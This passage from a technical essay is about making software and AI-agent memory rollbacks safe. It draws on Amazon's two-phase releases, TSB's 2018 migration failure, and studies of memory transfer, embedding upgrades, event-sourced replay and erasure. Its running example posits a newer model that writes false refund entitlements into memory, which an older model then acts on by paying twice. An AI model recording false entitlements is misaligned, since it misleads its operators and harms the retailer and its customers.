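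Amazon therefore waits between the two releases, usually for a few days. During this bake period, the engineers watch V2 to make sure they won't need V1 again. The wait helps only with faults that appear within those few days. If V2 contains an unrelated change that causes trouble after three weeks, the engineers can no longer roll back to V1.

After Activate, the servers must still be able to read XML, because everything written earlier is in that format. Engineers can remove support for reading XML only after they have rewritten every old record in JSON, a process they call backfilling. Backfilling may require extra tools that run while the service continues to read and write.

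The method also depends on Prepare reaching every server. Many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers are working, and any server still running V1 will fail when the others start writing JSON. When Amazon changed how servers communicated in its DynamoDB database, the engineer in charge checked every server after each phase, which Knight Capital did not do.

In some systems, separate programs read and write the data. Amazon generally upgrades the readers first, so that no writer produces JSON before the readers can handle it. When rolling back, it downgrades the writers first, so that they stop producing JSON before the readers lose the ability to read it. If the programs only exchange short-lived messages, engineers can go all the way back to V1 once the readers have processed the last JSON message. With stored records, they would first have to convert the JSON back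 to XML.

Adding a field may not need two phases, but a rollback can still erase data. Suppose version 2 adds a gift message to each order, and the shop then rolls back to version 1. When a customer changes her address, version 1 loads the order and saves it again, erasing the gift message if it saves only the fields it has code for. Amazon's engineers avoid this where they can by having programs keep unknown fields and write them back unchanged. They also store a format number with each piece of data so operators can see which formats are still in use.

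### One changed number

Old and new versions exchange messages as well as sharing stored data. In another of AWS's examples, two servers send each other a signal, called a heartbeat, every five seconds. If one receives no heartbeat within that time, it treats the other as failed and closes the connection. An engineer changes the interval from five seconds to ten.

Changing a single number so that servers send a signal every ten seconds instead of every five does not touch the database, but it is unsafe both to release and to roll back. During the release, servers still running the old version close connections after five seconds without a signal. This happens across the whole group of servers, even though every machine is working. Rolling back gradually mixes the two versions again and causes the same failure. Two phases also solve this problem. The first release makes all servers wait ten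 seconds while still sending every five, and the second lengthens the sending interval.

Because people easily miss such faults when they read code, Amazon runs what it calls upgrade-downgrade tests. Engineers install the new version on about half the servers in a test system, then on the rest, and then roll back in the same stages. Throughout the test, a program creates records and reads them back in quick succession. Each stage lasts long enough for every kind of job to run at least once. The change passes if no errors or unexpected behaviour appear. AWS says engineers can typically split a change that fails into two changes that are each safe.

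The test system has to resemble the production system. In one case at Amazon, each service in the test system had only one server, so two versions never ran together and the test missed a fault that later caused errors in production. In another, the test system had several servers, but the engineers updated them all at once to save time, with the same result.

Even a realistic test can miss a version that misreads data without failing. If version 1 treated a partly returned order as fully returned, it would run without errors and refund too much. To catch this, the shop would have to think to include a partly returned order in the test, and check refund amounts as well as error messages.

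### TSB, April 2018

In 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, carried out a migration that it could not reverse. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds's computer systems. Sabadell, a Spanish bank, bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a new British version of Sabadell's platform.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB's contract with Lloyds allowed it to leave either by migrating to another platform or by taking a copy of Lloyds's platform and having another company run it. In December 2015 the board preferred migration but kept its right to the copy. The minutes record its concern that the bank would be left without a computer system if it gave up this right and then found the migration unworkable.

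The way back closed in steps:

- On 12 April 2018 TSB was due to give Lloyds formal notice that it would leave by migration, as its board had decided two days earlier. The notice ended its right to the copy and to long-term use of Lloyds's platform.
- On 20 April it began moving the data. Until the new platform opened, TSB could presumably still have stopped and gone back to Lloyds's platform after the weekend.
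- On 22 April it went live. After that, the regulator found, there was only a "very short window" in which to stop the shutdown of the old platform.

The board took the first of these steps before it knew whether the new platform was ready. When it met on 10 April, none of the bank's departments had completed their statements of readiness. When the board reviewed the evidence and approved the migration on 18 April, eight essential functions still needed to pass their tests or have a workaround.

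TSB converted its data successfully. Chief executive Paul Pester told the Treasury Committee (*Service Disruption at TSB*, 2018) that the bank had moved 1.3 billion records from about 80 Lloyds systems into one, after nine trial migrations and four dress rehearsals. He said the £31 billion in customers' accounts "balanced to the penny".

The services built on that data failed. Two data centres were meant to share the work, but the system often sent customers who had logged in at one centre to the other, where they had no session and got an error message. TSB had tested performance with only one of the centres. Pester said that in the first days only about half of the customers who tried to log in succeeded. People who could not bank online telephoned or went to branches, which also had technical faults. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints in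 the following year and £32.7 million in compensation. TSB did not return to normal operation until 10 December, more than seven months after the migration. The two regulators fined it a total of £48.65 million.

Unlike the merging of the name columns, TSB's migration did not destroy the old data, all of which Lloyds's platform had held on Friday. The regulators attribute TSB's inability to return to that platform to the contract and the shutdown. Even if Lloyds had kept the platform running, the second condition would soon have made returning difficult. Customers began making payments on the new platform as soon as it opened, and TSB would have had to convert these back into the formats of some 80 systems.

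People disagree about whether TSB should have moved its customers in groups. TSB says it did migrate in stages, because it moved cash machines, card payments and the mobile app earlier, but it moved almost all customer data in one weekend. Its reasons included cost, the difficulty of moving between two providers' platforms, its belief that Lloyds was resistant, and its wish for customers to keep seeing all their accounts together. Tech Monitor reports that Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB's board hired to investigate, concluded that the bank had not given "sufficient consideration" to whether a single migration event was right.

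Moving a small group first would have worked like a canary release, though it might not have revealed every fault. TSB ran a trial in which up to 2,000 staff used the new services as customers, but that was too few to reproduce what happened when the whole bank moved. If TSB had moved customers in several larger groups, it could have stopped when the problems appeared and spared most of them.

### Rolling forward instead

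After 22 April, TSB had to roll forward while customers were using the new platform. The Financial Conduct Authority criticised the bank for not preparing enough for this. The bank's practice exercises assumed that staff would solve problems within a few days, but many took weeks. The supplier responsible for repairs did not take part in the last exercise.

Engineers also roll forward by choice. Suppose a fault costs h euros an hour, a fix takes F hours, a rollback takes B hours, and going back causes a further loss of L euros through discarded data or the work of converting it. Rolling forward is then cheaper if

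h × (F − B) < L.

Suppose the shop's tax error costs €200 an hour, a rollback takes half an hour, and converting the new orders costs €6,000. A fix that takes eight hours is then the better choice, because the extra seven and a half hours of errors cost only €1,500. If the fix takes three days, the extra time costs €14,300 and the shop should roll back. The two options cost the same when the fix takes about 30 hours.

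Rolling forward therefore suits a fault that engineers understand and can fix quickly, particularly if they can limit the harm by turning off one feature. It also makes sense when a rollback would remove a lot of good work. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* warns that if a team releases many independent changes together, a fault in one forces it to revert all of them. Smaller releases reduce L. They also make faults easier to find, which reduces F.

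The calculation is weak because nobody can estimate F, the time to fix a fault, before finding the cause. When the cause is unknown and the harm is serious, engineers have good reason to roll back first and investigate afterwards. AWS recommends starting the rollback automatically, but the program that does this must not go back past a point of no return. If it restored V1 after V3 had written JSON, V1 would be unable to read the data, and nobody would be there to notice the new fault.

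Once a migration can no longer be reversed, engineers can still recover the old behaviour. They take version 1's code, add the parts of version 2 that read and write the new format, and release the result as version 3. In the shop, version 3 would calculate tax as version 1 did but could also handle partly returned orders. Building version 3 takes longer than switching back to a stored version because somebody has to write and test the combined code. Nobody has to find the original fault, provided that it isn't in the code kept from version 2.

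## When an earlier model must read a later model's memory

If Amazon's engineers restored a version that could not read JSON, it would fail on the first JSON record, and they would soon know. The retailer gets no such warning when it restores model A and gives it a week of model B's notes. Model A accepts any text, including text it misinterprets, so the first sign that premise 3 has failed may be a wrong payment.

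Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes two failures that can occur when servers running different versions share data. A server may be unable to read what another wrote, or it may read it but interpret it differently. With strict file formats, most failures are of the first kind, which engineers can see. An earlier model can almost always read notes that a later model wrote in ordinary language, so it is more likely to misinterpret them, which engineers may not notice.

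### Why free text raises no error

Version 1 of the shop's software can stop with an error when it reads an order marked "partly returned", because that status is not on its permitted list.

A language model can process any note short enough to fit in its context window, whether the note is clear, garbled or full of another model's private abbreviations. Software splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes from them how probable each possible next token is. No sequence of tokens counts as invalid, so even a garbled note doesn't trigger an error.

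Suppose a retailer's later model, B, writes "refund ok" once a customer has confirmed that her money arrived. The earlier model, A, always used the same words for a refund it had approved but not yet paid. After the rollback, A reads B's note, assumes the customer is still waiting for her 40 euros, and pays her again. The note was accurate in B's usage and the logs look normal, so the retailer would find the mistake only by checking payments against its ledger.

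A database field for the refund's status that allowed only "approved", "paid" and "refused" would have prevented this misreading. It would not stop B from entering "paid" for a refund that it never made, because a schema checks only the form of a record.

### An experiment with two models and four kinds of memory

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) measures how well one model can use memory that another model wrote. Goyal and Ray composed 48 artificial histories and asked 160 questions about each. The questions concerned plain facts, facts that changed over time, contradictions, chains of relations, and things with more than one name. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from its training, and a program could mark them exactly.

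The two models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which both have fewer than 10 billion weights and are free to download. Goyal and Ray stored each history in four formats:

- **Raw history.** The reader gets the complete record every time.
- **Retrieved passages.** The system cuts the record into short passages and uses embeddings to fetch the eight that best match a question.
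- **Notes.** A model summarises the history in its own words, up to a size limit of 128 KiB.
- **A knowledge graph with a fixed schema.** A model fills in facts of a set form, such as "project A – deadline – Friday", using relation names that are the same for every model.

Raw history and passages keep the original wording, so it makes no difference which model was in service when the system stored them. For notes and graphs, Goyal and Ray had each model read its own memory and then the other's. Their measure of retained performance is

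(score with inherited memory − chance) / (score with the reader's own memory − chance).

A value of 1 means that the reader lost nothing by inheriting. Chance is practically zero here, since nobody guesses a random code.

| Memory | Reader | Correct with its own memory | Correct with the other model's | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.62% | 47.53% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.19% | 33.91% | −13.28 |
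| Graph | Llama | 84.56% | 84.45% | −0.11 |
| Graph | Qwen | 98.78% | 98.80% | +0.02 |

Models scored almost the same with inherited graphs as with their own. The average difference was 0.04 of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. It mattered much more which model had written the notes. Qwen retained about 72% of its performance when it read Llama's notes, while Llama did about a quarter better with Qwen's notes than with its own.

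Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray committed to four tests, each with a threshold of five points. One was whether notes lose more than five points when the writer changes, averaged over both directions. The average penalty was −1.47 points, so inherited notes did slightly better. But a retailer that rolls back moves notes only from the later model to the earlier one, so this average alone doesn't show that its notes would transfer safely.

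The asymmetry seems to arise because Qwen writes better notes. In a preliminary trial with a larger size limit, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's took up more space.

### From a change of model to a rollback

After a rollback, the older model reads memory that the newer one wrote. If the newer model takes better notes, as newer models often will, the older one might do better with them than with its own. Experiments on a different kind of memory, notes about how to do a task, are consistent with this. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that a weaker model gained substantially from procedures worked out by a stronger one. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), Yao, Zou and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots and write itself lessons after each attempt. Weaker models given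 these lessons unchanged also improved.

Notes on how to do a task may transfer better than notes on what happened. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from unrelated kinds of programming tasks. General insights raised the average score by 3.7 points, while full records of earlier commands raised it by only 1.1 and lowered scores on two of the six benchmarks. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found that skills drawn from several models' work transferred to other models with 73.1% accuracy, 13.7 points higher than skills drawn from the best single model. Advice transfers better when it leaves out detail, but that doesn't help with facts such as a customer's new address, where the detail is what the later model needs to keep.

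None of these experiments tested a rollback. Goyal and Ray compared models from two companies, and successive versions from one developer may have more similar writing habits. They also swapped the whole memory, whereas after a rollback model A would find its own older notes mixed with a week of B's. Both models were small, and even with their own notes they answered fewer than half the questions. The graph had an advantage because Goyal and Ray designed its schema around the kinds of events in their histories, whereas a shop's customers will tell the assistant things the schema has no field for. The models also consulted the graph by a different method.

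Unlike B, the writers in these studies were also working as intended. The better A understands B's notes, the more reliably it will act on the false entitlements in them.

### Missing facts and misread ones

Goyal and Ray tested where the notes failed by giving the reader the exact stored notes that bore on a question, and then the original event instead. If the right notes helped, the system had failed to find them. If only the original event helped, the writer had left something out or garbled it. Answers based on the notes fell 58.4 points short of a perfect score. Writing accounted for 46.7 of those points and retrieval for 3.6. The remaining 8.1 came from questions that the models missed even when given the original event.

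Most of the loss came from facts that the notes left out or recorded in an unusable form, not from the reader misunderstanding unfamiliar phrasing. Rewriting the notes in the reader's own style did not help. Scores fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes and by 4.2 when Llama rewrote Qwen's, partly because Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. This is some evidence against the worry that an old model will misread a new one, but it is limited because random codes are hard to misread and the questions did not test ambiguous phrases like "refund ok".

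A also can't detect facts that B left out. For example, B might note that a customer "had a problem with a delivery, resolved" without recording that it had sent a replacement. Many different conversations could have produced the same note, so nobody can reconstruct the conversation from it. Summarising therefore fails the first of the two conditions for reversing a migration.

The attempts at repair confirm this. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if the reader then scored at least 90% of what it would score with fresh memory of its own.

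| What the repair started from | Qwen repairs Llama's memory | Llama repairs Qwen's memory |
|---|---|---|
| The notes alone | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| The raw history, to write new notes | 34 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| The graph's records, rebuilt to the shared schema | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Qwen's successful repairs from raw history cost a median of $0.76 each. Llama failed every time because it reached its output limit before finishing, though a higher limit might have changed that. It probably didn't need to repair anything, since it already did better with Qwen's notes than with its own. But the failure matters for rollbacks because the old model may be the weaker one, and a retailer that has lost access to B would have to rely on A for repairs. The raw conversations are useful only if some available model can process them. Keeping them also creates a privacy risk, so Goyal and Ray recommend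 encrypting them, restricting access and scheduling their deletion.

A retailer could test how well A reads B's notes before it switches back. In the experiment, a score on 20 of the 160 questions predicted the score on the other 140 with an average error of about 10 points. A test that imprecise isn't enough to approve a rollback, but it can identify a disastrous one in time to stop it. Every night that B is in service, the retailer could take 20 facts from its order database and check whether A can find them in B's notes.

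### Embedding upgrades as schema migrations

Even a clear note is useless if the program doesn't find it. The search depends on the embedding model, which is separate from the model that talks to customers. A retailer that keeps the same embedding model can switch between A and B without changing the index. Switching causes problems if engineers upgrade the embedding model and the customer-facing model at the same time.

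Changing the embedding model is an awkward schema migration because it changes what the lists of numbers in the index mean without changing their form, much as the refund tool's switch from cents to euros did. If the new lists differ in length from the old ones, the database rejects the comparison. If they have the same length, the database computes a similarity score as usual, but the score is unreliable.

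Goyal and Ray tested this with versions 1.0 and 1.5 of one embedding model, bge-large-en. Both produce lists of 1,024 numbers, and the two versions' lists had a similarity of 0.904, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

| Search index | Correct answers | Gain over the old index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All passages embedded with version 1.0 | 42.57% | – |
| Half with version 1.0, half with 1.5 | 47.53% | +4.96 |
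| All passages embedded with version 1.5 | 54.47% | +11.90 |

The half-migrated index produced no errors and performed better than the old one, so engineers watching the scores might have thought the upgrade was a modest success, even though it had lost nearly 60% of the gain. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) also warns that one database cannot mix embeddings from different versions of the same model.

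A careless rollback also produces a mixed index. Suppose the upgraded embedding model runs from Monday to Friday and adds its lists of numbers for that week's notes to the index. When the retailer restores the old embedding model on Friday, the program again searches well among the notes from before Monday, but it tends to miss the notes model B wrote that week, such as a record of Wednesday's change of address or a refund already paid. To the retailer, it looks as if model A has forgotten this information, but A never received the notes.

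Unlike summarising, this migration is reversible as long as the retailer keeps the notes as plain text and can still run the old embedding model. Engineers can then discard the new lists and compute the old kind again. The retailer may lose access to the old model if it rents that model and the supplier retires it.

Re-embedding is inexpensive for a shop but takes a lot of computing for a search engine. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, OpenAI charges $0.02 or $0.13 per million tokens, depending on the model. At those prices, re-embedding ten million 100-token notes would cost $20 or $130. Encoding a public collection of 138 million documents takes more than ten hours on eight high-end processors, and a collection of billions takes days.

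### Adapters that postpone the work

Operators of large collections have looked for ways to adopt a new embedding model without recomputing everything first. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposes translating the queries instead of the documents. When a query q arrives, the new model computes its embedding, f_new(q), and a small function g, the adapter, converts this into roughly what the old model would have produced:

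g(f_new(q)) ≈ f_old(q).

The program then uses the result to search the old index. To find g, engineers embed a sample of documents with both models (Vejendla used 20,000 out of a million) and choose the function that brings the paired lists closest together. The simplest version of g is a rotation, and the most accurate in his tests was a small neural network.

Vejendla reports that for text the adapters reached 95–99% of the recall of a fully re-embedded index. New queries sent to the old index without an adapter reached only 59–72%. Recall here is the share of the correct items that appear in a search's first ten results. The adapter adds less than 10 microseconds to a search. Vejendla also claims that it cuts computation more than a hundredfold, but he bases this on an estimate that re-embedding a million items takes about 100 processor-hours, and elsewhere he says the same job takes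 an hour or less.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, object that he should have compared the adapter with not upgrading, which leaves the old model searching the old index. In one of their upgrades, the old model had a recall of 0.8335 and the new one 0.8805, so an adapter has to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall just to match the old one. The best of the five adapter types they tried reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model on only one pair, two sizes of the same model family, and by at most 0.0044.

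The gap between 64% and Vejendla's figures may be partly due to differences between the tests. He used documents as queries and counted as correct whatever the new model would have retrieved, while Zhao and colleagues' main test used passages judged relevant to search queries. Zhao and colleagues' adapter did reach 98% on a pair of models for program code, but the old model did even better.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a method in which the old index nominates, say, 50 candidates for each query. The new model embeds any candidates it has not yet processed and picks the best ten. Searches are then nearly as good as with a finished new index, and the work is spread out. If the collection has N documents, each query brings up K candidates and m queries have arrived, the new model will have embedded on average at most this share of the collection:

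1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ.

With a million documents, 50 candidates and 6,980 queries, this gives 29%. The measured share was lower, at 25–27%, because popular documents come up repeatedly. The operator must still embed the remaining documents before retiring the old index. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reuse changes when an operator re-encodes the documents, but that the operator still has to re-encode all of them. This follows from the definition of a finished migration and needed no experiment. Vejendla lists the same point among his method's limitations.

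Postponement helps an operator who may want to go back, because the old index stays whole in the meantime. But that index covers only the old documents. In the method with nominated candidates, new documents go into a separate index made with the new model and get no embedding from the old one. After a rollback, the program would find every note from before Monday but none of B's until somebody embedded that week's notes with the old model. This is a small job for a week of notes, but somebody has to remember to do it.

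An adapter could translate the old model's queries to work with the new index. Engineers would have to fit it in the opposite direction, and it would not help if the new embeddings were themselves the problem.

### Keeping both indexes

The retailer can avoid the gap by keeping two complete indexes and embedding every new note with both models. Switching the search back then takes seconds, as in a blue-green deployment. Zhao and colleagues say this doubles the storage and the work for every write, and Vejendla adds that the operator needs twice the serving capacity. For ten million notes, a second index of 1,024 numbers per note takes about 41 gigabytes at four bytes a number, which is very little storage for a retailer.

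LinkedIn typically has to drop older embeddings when it introduces new ones because it lacks the capacity for both, according to *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Other models at the company take the embeddings as input and need retraining for each new version, so a migration can take months or even quarters. To avoid this delay, LinkedIn uses a table of weights to convert each new embedding into an approximation of the old kind. Models built for the old version can then keep working with new data, and the company found no loss in its trials. A retailer could use such a conversion to fill the old index with approximate entries for B's notes while it computes the exact ones.

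### Prepare and Activate for notes

The retailer could try to introduce model B's notes by Amazon's two-phase method.

| Step | Changing XML to JSON | Changing from A's notes to B's |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | All servers learn to read JSON but still write XML | A gets instructions for reading B's notes; B starts answering customers, but A still writes the notes |
| Check | Engineers confirm that every server can read JSON | Engineers test A on a sample of B's notes |
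| Activate | Servers start writing JSON | B starts writing the notes |
| Backfill | A program rewrites the old XML as JSON | B writes new notes from the old conversations |

The retailer could have A write the notes while B talks to customers, though it would then pay for two models. This makes the rollback easier, because A comes back to notes in its own style, but B has to work from A's notes during the trial. Going by Goyal and Ray's figures, if A were Llama and B were Qwen, B would answer 34% of the questions correctly with A's notes instead of 47% with its own. After a rollback, A would score 38% with its own notes instead of 48% with B's. In that case the precaution would do harm both before and after the rollback, so the retailer should test how well each model works from the other's notes before adopting it. The retailer could also have both models write notes on every conversation,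 like a program that fills old and new columns at once, and have each model read its own, though A's notes would still include the refunds that B had promised.

Amazon's engineers can add a JSON reader to version 1's code without changing anything else, then check whether each server has it. The retailer has no real equivalent of this check, because nobody can add a reader for B's notes to A's weights. The retailer can explain B's habits in A's prompt, but A may apply the explanation to one note and not to the next. It can train A further on B's notes, but that produces a new model, which may also behave differently towards customers. Testing a sample shows what share of those notes A interpreted correctly, but doesn't guarantee that it will interpret the rest correctly.

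Ordinary code can properly check fixed fields and reject what it doesn't recognise. The retailer could therefore keep refunds, addresses and entitlements in fields and use free text only for the rest. It could then introduce a new field or status in two phases, as with any other format change.

Backfilling is the riskiest step. A program that converts XML to JSON can keep every value, and engineers can verify that it did. But when B rewrites A's old notes, it may drop details, as Llama did with identifiers. If the retailer then deletes A's notes and the conversations they came from, no model can recover those details.

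## Event sourcing: rebuilding memory from a log

Under premise 4, the retailer has to remove model B's false entitlements and keep Wednesday's change of address. A backup can't separate the two, so the retailer needs a record of the individual changes.

Some ordinary software keeps such a record. In event sourcing, which the programmer Martin Fowler described in a 2005 article, a program stores every change as an entry in an event log. It only adds to this log, and it computes the current state from the entries. When a customer moves, an ordinary database overwrites her old address, while an event log keeps both "address set to 4 Mill Lane" and "address changed to 9 Hill Road". The program applies these entries in order to find her current address.

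Engineers call this computation replay. If s₀ is the empty state and eᵢ is the i-th event, then

sᵢ = apply(sᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

and the last s is the current state. Replay takes longer as the log grows, so engineers save snapshots, which are copies of the computed state at particular moments, and replay only the events that came later. A snapshot looks like a backup, but restoring it need not lose anything, because the log still holds every later event.

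### One wrong entry in an account

Suppose the shop gives its customers store credit. On Tuesday a clerk credits a €40 refund to the wrong customer. On Wednesday the program adds a 10% bonus to every balance above €80.

| Day | Event | Balance at the time | Balance on replay without Tuesday's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Gift card, +€50 | €50 | €50 |
| Tuesday | Another customer's refund, +€40 | €90 | €50 |
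| Wednesday | 10% bonus on balances above €80 | €99 | €50 |
| Thursday | Purchase, −€30 | €69 | €20 |

On Friday the shop can replay the log without the wrong credit, which gives €20. It can instead do what accountants do and add a reversing entry of −€40, which gives €29. The €9 difference is Wednesday's bonus, which the customer got only because of the mistake. Replay removes the bonus even if nobody knows about it, whereas with reversing entries somebody has to notice the bonus and reverse it too.

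However, the reversing entry preserves what happened, including the €99 that the customer saw on Wednesday. If she had spent €60 on Thursday, replay without the credit would give a balance of −€10, even though the program would have refused that purchase without the credit. Replay shows what the balance would be if everybody had acted the same way without the mistake, but they might have acted differently.

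The result also depends on what the log recorded on Wednesday. If the entry is "apply the bonus rule", replay applies the rule to the corrected balance and adds nothing. If the entry is "bonus of €9", replay adds €9 again and the balance ends at €29. The same problem arises when an AI system's log contains a model's answers.

### What replay needs

Replay works only if the log is complete. If a clerk changes a balance directly in the database, the next replay loses the change.

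The code that applies the events must also be deterministic, so that it gives the same result every time. A bonus rule that checks today's date would work on Wednesday but fail in a replay on Friday. The log has to include answers from outside services. If the shop converted a refund from dollars at Tuesday's exchange rate, the log must contain that rate, because the bank will quote a different one on Friday. The program must not resend old e-mails or payments during the replay.

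Finally, the program must read every event format it has ever used. Amazon's engineers could stop supporting XML once they had rewritten all their old records as JSON. A team using event sourcing can keep the code that reads old formats indefinitely, or rewrite the log, which makes it harder to prove that nobody has tampered with it. Event sourcing therefore doesn't eliminate migrations, but it makes them easier for derived records, which a program or model computes from other records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping an unchanging record of what an agent observed and a separate memory derived from it. When the memory's format changes, engineers rebuild the memory from the record.

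### Recording the model's answers

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) applies event sourcing to AI agents. Its program, ActiveGraph, logs the agent's goals and rules, its calls to tools and models, their responses, and the agent's outputs. Each entry can point to the one that caused it, so an engineer can trace a conclusion back to a particular model call.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. ActiveGraph therefore stores each answer with a hash of the request, a short code computed from the prompt, the model's name, the available tools and the required output format. During replay, the program computes the hash again and takes the matching answer from the log. Because replay doesn't call the model, it costs little and still works after the supplier has retired the model.

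In strict replay, ActiveGraph runs the agent's ordinary code again and compares each new event with the recorded one. It stops at the first difference, which exposes code that reads the clock or picks random numbers. A successful strict replay proves that the code and the log together reproduce the run. It is not evidence that the model would give the same answers again, or that those answers were correct. If B wrote a false entitlement, strict replay would reproduce it word for word.

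Nakajima demonstrates ActiveGraph on research into three companies. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs produced identical logs, but both used prerecorded answers. He doesn't claim that agents do their tasks better with ActiveGraph. It has no snapshots yet, so it replays even a run of a million events from the beginning.

To get rid of a false note, the retailer would have to replay a history in which the note was never written. Suppose B wrote the note on Tuesday and used it on Wednesday to write a customer profile. Without the note, Wednesday's request has a different hash, so no stored answer matches it. In its default mode, ActiveGraph then calls the model again. From there on, the replay is as unpredictable as the original run.

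The retailer also has to choose which model answers. B might repeat its mistake. If A answers instead and the replay includes the conversations, the customers' recorded messages will be replies to what B said, not to what A says. The retailer should leave the conversations as they were and replay only the note-writing, with the refund tool disconnected.

### Restoring the whole memory

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) avoids replay by saving a snapshot of the entire memory, with a short description of the change, whenever an agent writes to it. The program also adds each write to an event log. To roll back, the program loads an earlier snapshot and deletes the later ones. It never has to call a model to rebuild a note, but it needs a lot of storage. For example, 10,000 notes of 500 bytes take up 5 megabytes, while 10,000 full snapshots, one after each note, take up about 25 gigabytes.

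Users can ask for a rollback in their own words, and ChronoMem searches the descriptions for the version they mean. This search works poorly: on LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, its first choice was right for 20.5% of requests. On MemoryAgentBench, another test of agents' memory, the paper gives 33.4% in a table and 39.4% in the text. The retailer knows it wants Sunday night's version, so it could skip the search and select that version by number.

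Su and colleagues also tested whether an agent answers as if the later updates had never happened. They gave the agent a complete history, asked it to roll back to an earlier point, and then asked questions about the state at that point. The table gives the range of results across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

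| Method | LoCoMo, F1 | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to roll back, with memory unchanged | 0.9–2.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| Put the whole history in the prompt and ask the model to ignore the later part | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Search the history for relevant notes | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |

Telling a model to ignore later information worked much worse than removing it, so the retailer can't rely on a line in A's prompt telling it to disregard what B wrote. But ChronoMem's scores are low, and Su and colleagues did not test an agent that had never received the later updates, so it is unclear how many errors came from choosing the wrong version and how many these small models would have made anyway.

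For the retailer, even a perfect score would meet only half of what premise 4 requires, because the week's good records would be gone too.

### Logs and the duty to delete

An event log keeps everything, but the operator may have a legal duty to delete some of it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) notes that EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay". Snapshots have the same problem. If a customer has her data deleted on Tuesday and the retailer restores Sunday's snapshot on Friday, the data come back.

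Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, build this into their definition of a correct rollback:

L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀)).

M_t is the memory now, M_t₀ is the memory at the earlier moment t₀, and L selects the part in active use. P_t removes whatever today's rules on deletion and access forbid. The retailer has to keep its list of deletion requests somewhere the rollback doesn't affect.

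Engineers can also encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key when somebody asks for deletion. This makes every copy in the log and in old backups unreadable, without anybody having to find them. Replay then has to skip that record and may give a different result.

Destroying a record's key does not erase its content if a model has copied that content elsewhere. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user tells her assistant a new door code. The assistant saves the code as a fact, includes it in a summary of the day, and a week later writes a profile from that summary. To test how often such copies survive, the team inserted 71 secrets into conversations from the LoCoMo dataset, had Qwen2.5-7B write the memory, and then deleted the original messages. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current keys could still find 70 of the secrets, or at least their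 topics. When each record had its own key, the attacker still found 67.

The paper's system, LinEra, computes the key of each derived record from the keys of all its source records. Once LinEra destroys the key to the original message, nobody can compute the keys to the summary or the profile. The attacker then found none of the 71.

### Summaries of summaries

LinEra protects secrets but loses many other records. Nobody can tell for certain which parts of a prompt influenced a model's summary, so LinEra treats everything in the prompt as a source. When a message is deleted, every summary whose prompt included it becomes unreadable, even if the model used nothing from that message.

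The number of memories lost depends on how much the model reads when it writes them. In one arrangement, Qwen2.5-7B read a whole conversation session and three earlier memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. When Ameur and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the messages, 73.0% of the derived memories became unreadable. In the other arrangement, the model read only four messages at a time and no earlier memories, and the same deletion made 3.8% unreadable.

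A short formula explains most of this difference. Suppose a memory depends, directly or through other memories, on f original messages, and the operator deletes each message with probability p. The memory survives only if all f messages do, so the chance of losing it is

1 − (1 − p)ᶠ.

With p = 0.01, this is about 4% for a memory that depends on four messages and 63% for one that depends on a hundred. The session summaries depended on an average of 181.5 messages, because each included earlier summaries that had their own sources. Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each memory separately and predicted a loss of 77.2% for the session summaries and 3.8% for the four-message windows, close to what they measured.

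For questions whose evidence had survived the deletion, the F1 score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with short windows. When the model rewrote the affected summaries from the remaining messages, the session-summary score returned to 27.9. This took 19 minutes on one processor for 169 sessions, so even a large loss can be repaired quickly if the operator still has the conversations.

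The 73.0% measures what LinEra removes, and the deleted messages probably affected fewer records. Ameur and colleagues also tried treating only the three most similar items in the prompt as sources. In a run with a smaller model on five conversations, this reduced the loss from 74.8% to 19.4%. But with the larger model, it left traces of 13 of the 71 secrets. A retailer might accept that risk when cleaning up refund notes, but it shouldn't when removing door codes.

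Short windows seem the better choice for an operator who may have to remove things later. They also gave better answers in these tests, although a model that reads four messages at a time can't connect today's complaint with one from last month. All the models tested were small, and larger ones may lose less information when they summarise a long session.

### Repairing only the affected records

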